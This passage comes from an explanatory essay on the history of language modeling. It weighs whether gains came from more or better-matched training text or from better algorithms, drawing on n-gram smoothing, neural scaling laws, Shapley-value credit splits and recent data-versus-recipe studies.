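A year later, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, described 5-gram models trained on up to about 2 trillion words, with as many as 300 billion different n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing was expensive at that size because it has to count the different contexts of every word and then calculate normalized probabilities across many machines. Brants and colleagues replaced it with Stupid Backoff:

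- S(w | h) = c(h w)/c(h), if w followed h in training
- S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′), otherwise

As before, h′ is the context without its earliest word. If "party on" occurs 20 times, the relative frequencies of the words that followed it add up to 1. Stupid Backoff does not reduce these frequencies, but it also gives positive scores to other words, so the total exceeds 1. The scores are therefore not probabilities, and a program must normalize them before it can compute perplexity. A translation system can still use the unnormalized scores to rank candidate sentences.

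Stupid Backoff needed much less computation than Kneser-Ney. On 400 machines, processing 31 billion words of web news took two days with Kneser-Ney and eight hours with Stupid Backoff. On the full web corpus, Stupid Backoff took about a day on 1,500 machines, and Brants and colleagues did not attempt Kneser-Ney.

"Large Language Models in Machine Translation" (2007) evaluated language models by how well they helped translate Arabic into English, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Each doubling of the text added roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on news corpora but only about 0.15 on general web text. The web text was both the largest corpus and the worst match for the news articles in the test, so the smaller gain could reflect diminishing returns, a poor match or both.

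As the training text grew, Stupid Backoff's deficit against Kneser-Ney shrank from 0.85 BLEU points to 0.24. This is the best evidence that more text can make up for a cruder algorithm, but it concerns translation rather than prediction. Translation quality also depends on the model that proposes the candidate translations, so BLEU scores can hide differences in how well two language models predict text. On the 0.8 billion words of the One Billion Word benchmark, Chelba and colleagues still found a difference of 0.38 bits per word between the two methods.

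The history of machine translation supports both sides. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) recall a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality rose each time the training text grew, up to more than a trillion words. Quality rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each equal improvement required doubling the text. Once Google was using as much text as its hardware could handle, the next such improvement required paying for twice as many machines or waiting for computers to improve.

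Meanwhile, other researchers used grammar and meaning to improve translation from small training sets, and Google tested the promising methods at full scale. According to Saphra and colleagues, none of the inventions based on syntax or semantics lasted. Google's statistical system remained a table of phrases until it was retired. Neural translation abruptly displaced statistical systems of this kind, after a decade in which adding text had seemed unbeatable. This history supports crediting more text for the gains within one kind of model, and better algorithms for the gains from switching to another.

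Better algorithms also made large texts usable. University groups could not match Google's translation into English until 2013, when one group won a public evaluation on modest hardware. Saphra and colleagues credit KenLM, a program that estimated and stored large n-gram models efficiently. A perplexity comparison on a fixed text would not show this improvement, because the program leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

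Smoothing still mattered with a trillion words of text. Google's public tables of n-gram counts omitted every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, and Kneser-Ney relies heavily on rare sequences. Yuret (2008) designed a smoothing method for these incomplete tables, combining Kneser-Ney's counts of different contexts with the Dirichlet prior that MacKay and Peto had used. On the Brown Corpus, it cut perplexity by 31%, or 0.54 bits per word, compared with a baseline Kneser-Ney model. The missing counts had weakened that baseline, much as pruning does, so the figure overstates what the method would gain over Kneser-Ney with complete counts. Still, the result shows that poor smoothing could raise perplexity by about as much as several doublings of the training text would lower it.

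Later work removed the limit on context length. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All occurrences of any sequence are therefore adjacent, so a program can count them quickly without storing a table of n-grams. The model uses the longest recent context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Its most probable token was correct 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model.

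Without smoothing, infini-gram gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matched context, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Liu and colleagues interpolated it with neural models and lowered the perplexity of even the large ones. Very long matches therefore contain information that the networks had missed, but they work best as a supplement. Infini-gram mini, a 2025 successor, compresses the index to 44% of the text's size and is mainly for searching training corpora.

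### Better-matched text

The usefulness of training text depends on its content as well as its size. In *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000), Rosenfeld noted that, for modeling casual telephone conversations in speech recognition, 2 million words of transcribed conversations are much better than 140 million words of television and radio news. The news text is less useful because people on the telephone use different words and constructions.

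Even a small mismatch between training and test text can double perplexity. Rosenfeld reported this result for a model trained on Dow Jones newswire text and tested on Associated Press text from the same period, a loss of one bit per word. The n-gram models of Rosenfeld and Mikolov gained 0.13 to 0.26 bits per word from each doubling of the training text. At that rate, gaining one bit takes between 14 and 200 times as much text of the same kind as the test text.

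Rosenfeld also cited an informal estimate from IBM that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion. Brants and colleagues avoided this limit by using 5-grams. Their results are compatible with Rosenfeld's because more text helps most when the model can use longer contexts and the text suits the task.

Choosing training text carefully can look like an improvement in modeling. When Mikolov's group selected and reordered its news text by relevance, a recurrent network's cross-entropy fell by 0.16 bits per word, about what a 5-gram gains from doubling its text. Someone who compared only the two scores and the sizes of the corpora would credit the modeling algorithm, but the gain came from using a program to change the data.

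### How recurrent networks improved with text

The best early measurements of how neural networks benefit from more text come from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu. They trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks on samples of different sizes from the One Billion Word benchmark. For each sample, they looked for the network size with the lowest validation loss, so that networks that were too small would not limit the gains from more text.

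The loss of both designs followed a power law:

L = A × m^(−β)

Here m is the amount of training text, A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent β sets how quickly loss falls. The curve is a straight line with a slope of −β when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent was about 0.066 for both designs, so each doubling of the text multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.066), or 0.955. At a loss of 4 nats, doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits, and perplexity by 16%.

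The scaling exponent for language modeling was smaller than those Hestness and colleagues measured for machine translation (about 0.13) and speech recognition (about 0.3), so language models needed far more additional data for the same percentage cut in error.

Across the tasks studied, changes to the model shifted the curve of loss against training text but did not appear to change its slope. If two designs share an exponent, using the better one has the same effect as multiplying the text by a fixed factor, at every corpus size. With β = 0.066, a design that lowers the loss by 5% has the same effect as 0.95^(−1/0.066), or about 2.2, times as much text. This advantage stays the same as the corpus grows, rather than disappearing as the argument for text predicts.

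This result comes from two closely related designs, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, so the slope could still change when designs differ more. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, although they varied compute rather than text alone. A pure power law also cannot hold forever, because the loss would eventually fall below the entropy of the language.

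Hestness and colleagues enlarged their networks as they added text. The best network size grew more slowly than the text, with an exponent of roughly 0.7, so doubling the text required a network about 60% larger. The gain per doubling therefore came from both the added text and the larger network. Adding text alone yields a smaller gain, as it did for the small LSTM in Shazeer's experiment.

In a review of research on learning curves, Viering and Loog (2021) warn that the curves of two methods can cross, so no single number can rank the methods at every data size. That LSTM's curve crossed the 5-gram's somewhere between 10 and 100 billion words, so a benchmark at either size alone would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

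### What the fixed texts prove

A benchmark with a fixed training text removes the doubt about whether a gain came from more text. According to its website, the *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark* is meant to provide a standard training and test setup. The site also offers the log probability that each baseline model assigned to every word in the held-out sets, so later researchers could compare and combine predictions word by word.

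On this benchmark, the best single-model perplexity fell from 67.6 for the Kneser-Ney 5-gram to 30.0 for the character-input LSTM of 2016, a reduction of 1.17 bits per word. Both models were trained on the same 0.8 billion words. If each doubling of the training text had improved the 5-gram by 0.17 bits per word, as it did on Google's news corpus, the 5-gram would have needed about 90 billion words to match the LSTM. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from another corpus.

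The fall on the Penn Treebank, a text a thousandth of the size, was similar, at 1.2 bits between the single recurrent networks of 2011 and those of 2017. Neither fall can have come from more text or better-matched text, so progress did continue without new data.

New algorithms did not necessarily produce the whole fall in perplexity, because models also became larger and received more compute and tuning. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the LSTM's advantage over a simple recurrent network of comparable size accounts for only about 0.15 bits of the 1.17-bit fall. On the Penn Treebank, much of the gain credited to new designs came from tuning.

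The effects of size and method are hard to separate even here, because the gain depended on both the extra compute and the new methods that let researchers turn it into lower perplexity.

Using the same benchmark text for every model rules out better-matched data as a source of the gains, but repeated use can favor models that suit that text. Researchers publish the designs that score well on the benchmark, and some of those designs may suit its text better than other texts, as the cell from Zoph and Le's automatic search perhaps did.

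### Dividing the credit when both changed

Outside the fixed benchmarks, researchers usually changed the method and the training text together. Dividing the credit fairly requires testing both the old and the new method on both small and large amounts of text. Chen and Goodman did this for smoothing, testing each method on many training sizes. Mikolov did it with *Wall Street Journal* text, comparing a Kneser-Ney 5-gram with a mixture of that 5-gram and a recurrent network.

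| | 223,000 words | 37 million words | Saved by more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 415 | 212 | 0.97 bits |
| 5-gram with recurrent network | 333 | 133 | 1.32 bits |
| Saved by recurrent network | 0.32 bits | 0.67 bits | |

Perplexity fell from 415 at the top left to 133 at the bottom right, a reduction of 1.64 bits. The recurrent network accounts for either 19% or 41% of that reduction, depending on whether it is counted before or after the extra text, even though both calculations use the same four measurements. Adding the network to the small-text model first removes 0.32 bits, and the extra text then removes 1.32. Adding the text first removes 0.97 bits, and the network then removes 0.67.

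The difference of 0.35 bits appears only when the network and the extra text come together. Neither of them earned it alone. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group of players, averages each contributor's share over every possible order. Here there are two orders:

- recurrent network: (0.32 + 0.67)/2 = 0.50 bits, or 30%
- more text: (1.32 + 0.97)/2 = 1.15 bits, or 70%

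This splits the joint gain equally between the two. The rule treats both contributors alike, and their shares always add up to the total, but it is a convention for dividing credit and does not reveal an underlying cause.

In Rosenfeld's data the interaction is reversed. The maximum-entropy model with caches saved 0.72 bits with 1 million words of text but only 0.56 with 38 million, so the method accounts for more of the total gain if its effect is counted before that of the extra text.

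The split between algorithms and text also depends on the range of text covered. In Mikolov's experiment, the 5-gram had a perplexity of 283 with 6.4 million words of text, and the mixture had 200. Starting there instead of at 223,000 words raises the recurrent network's Shapley share from 30% to 54%, because the text then grows less than sixfold instead of 166-fold. The algorithm now accounts for slightly more of the gain than the text does, although the models and the test are the same.

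The experiment also treats the recurrent network as one change, although Mikolov found that the hidden layer had to grow with the text to keep its advantage. Separating the network's size from its design would add a third factor and raise the number of orders in which the factors can be introduced from two to six, and a fourth factor would raise it to 24.

### A split for 2012 to 2016

Ho and colleagues applied Shapley values with four contributors to their statistical formula for published perplexities. For the change from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, they report this division:

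| Contributor | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| More training text | 46.5% |
| More parameters | 12.7% |
| Better use of text | 35.9% |
| Better use of parameters | 4.9% |

More text and parameters together account for 59% of the gains, and better methods account for 41%. This appears to favour scale slightly, with more text as the largest single contributor.

The shares for better methods do not come from a comparison of the two networks, however. Ho and colleagues represent progress through "effective data", the amount of text that would give the same result with the methods of a reference year:

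effective data = D × e^((b/β)(Y − Y₀))

The fitted formula implies that effective data grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years. By this estimate, a 2016 model trained on 100 million words is equivalent to a 2012 model trained on 16 billion. Effective parameters hardly grow in the formula, so better use of parameters accounts for only a small share of the estimated gains.

The formula uses a model's publication date but not its memory cells, dropout or tuning. If someone had published the 2012 network again in 2016, its estimated contribution from algorithmic progress would have been the same as the LSTM's. The 35.9% is therefore an estimate of what four years of average progress contributed, and all the uncertainty in the estimated halving time also applies to it.

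The method also cannot distinguish better text from better use of text. D measures how many words a model was trained on, but not how clean or relevant they were. Suppose two models have the same size and were trained on the same number of words, but the later one has a lower loss because its corpus more closely resembles the test text. The formula attributes the difference to the later date, and so to better use of text.

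Improvements in the quality of training text should matter little for the models of 2012 to 2016, since most of them trained on the benchmark's own text. But Ho and colleagues fitted a single yearly rate to models from 2012 to 2023. Many of the later models trained on web collections and were then tested on the benchmarks, including some of the 25 models that Ho and colleagues evaluated themselves. If the quality of those collections improved, the yearly rate includes part of the resulting gain, and the method applied that same rate to the LSTM.

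Ho and colleagues took this approach from a 2022 analysis of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated that algorithms explained between 25% and 70% of the gains. Quoting the split for language models to a tenth of a percentage point doesn't mean anyone knows those shares much more precisely.

### The dispute over recent models

There has since been a dispute over whether "algorithmic progress" in large language models is really progress in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) objects that forecasters use the term for any gains that increased compute does not explain. Beren argues that most of these gains have come from better training data, at least while developers kept to one kind of model. Beren also concedes that real algorithmic progress seemed to be contributing more by 2025 than between 2022 and 2024, citing new attention designs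 and a new optimizer.

Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at small scale, and some readers concluded that data must explain the gap between these small measured gains and the larger published estimates. One of the coauthors rejected that inference in a discussion titled *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*. Their study measures loss rather than performance on practical tasks, and the paper does not claim that data explains the gap. Another participant pointed out that the published estimate also depends on loss, so better data might not have influenced it much.

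Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the question by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public corpora, with one of each to represent every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the optimizer, the activation functions and other parts of the transformer. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more heavily filtered collection.

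Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because each model had a different corpus and comparing losses across corpora would not be fair. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave the same improvement as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer recipe gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times as much.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent. When they tested every recipe with every corpus at a slightly lower budget, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. The gains seem to overlap more in their compute figures. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but when both the recipe and the corpus changed, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Even the top of their range, 1.65-fold a year, gives 20-fold.

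Here too, the credit depends on which change is counted first. If the new recipe comes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain and the data adds about 4-fold. If the data comes first, it gives a 12-fold gain and the recipe adds only about 1.25-fold. The factors of 12.0 and 3.7 therefore cannot both be counted in full. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes about 72% of the gain to data.

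Results also depend on how closely the corpus matches the test. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with the ordinary English questions in OLMES. Rosenfeld described the same effect for telephone speech and broadcast news. The filter behind UltraFineWeb uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model, so the "better data" in this comparison is partly the result of a better selection algorithm.

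One reader replied that the comparison should have used perplexity, the usual way to compare such models. Patel and Han could have scored every model on the same text, but this would have favoured whichever corpus most resembled that text. The choice of measure changed at least one ranking. At the largest budget, GPT-NeoX's recipe had a lower loss than GPT-2's on held-out text from an educational web corpus but did worse on OLMES.

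Experiments on small models may also overstate the value of clean data. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, whereas a large one can learn from a bigger, messier collection, and strict filtering might leave it training on the same pages dozens of times. Many changes to the transformer, on the other hand, serve mainly to keep very large training runs stable or affordable. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little benefit from them, just as a test on small LSTMs would not have shown the value of dropout.
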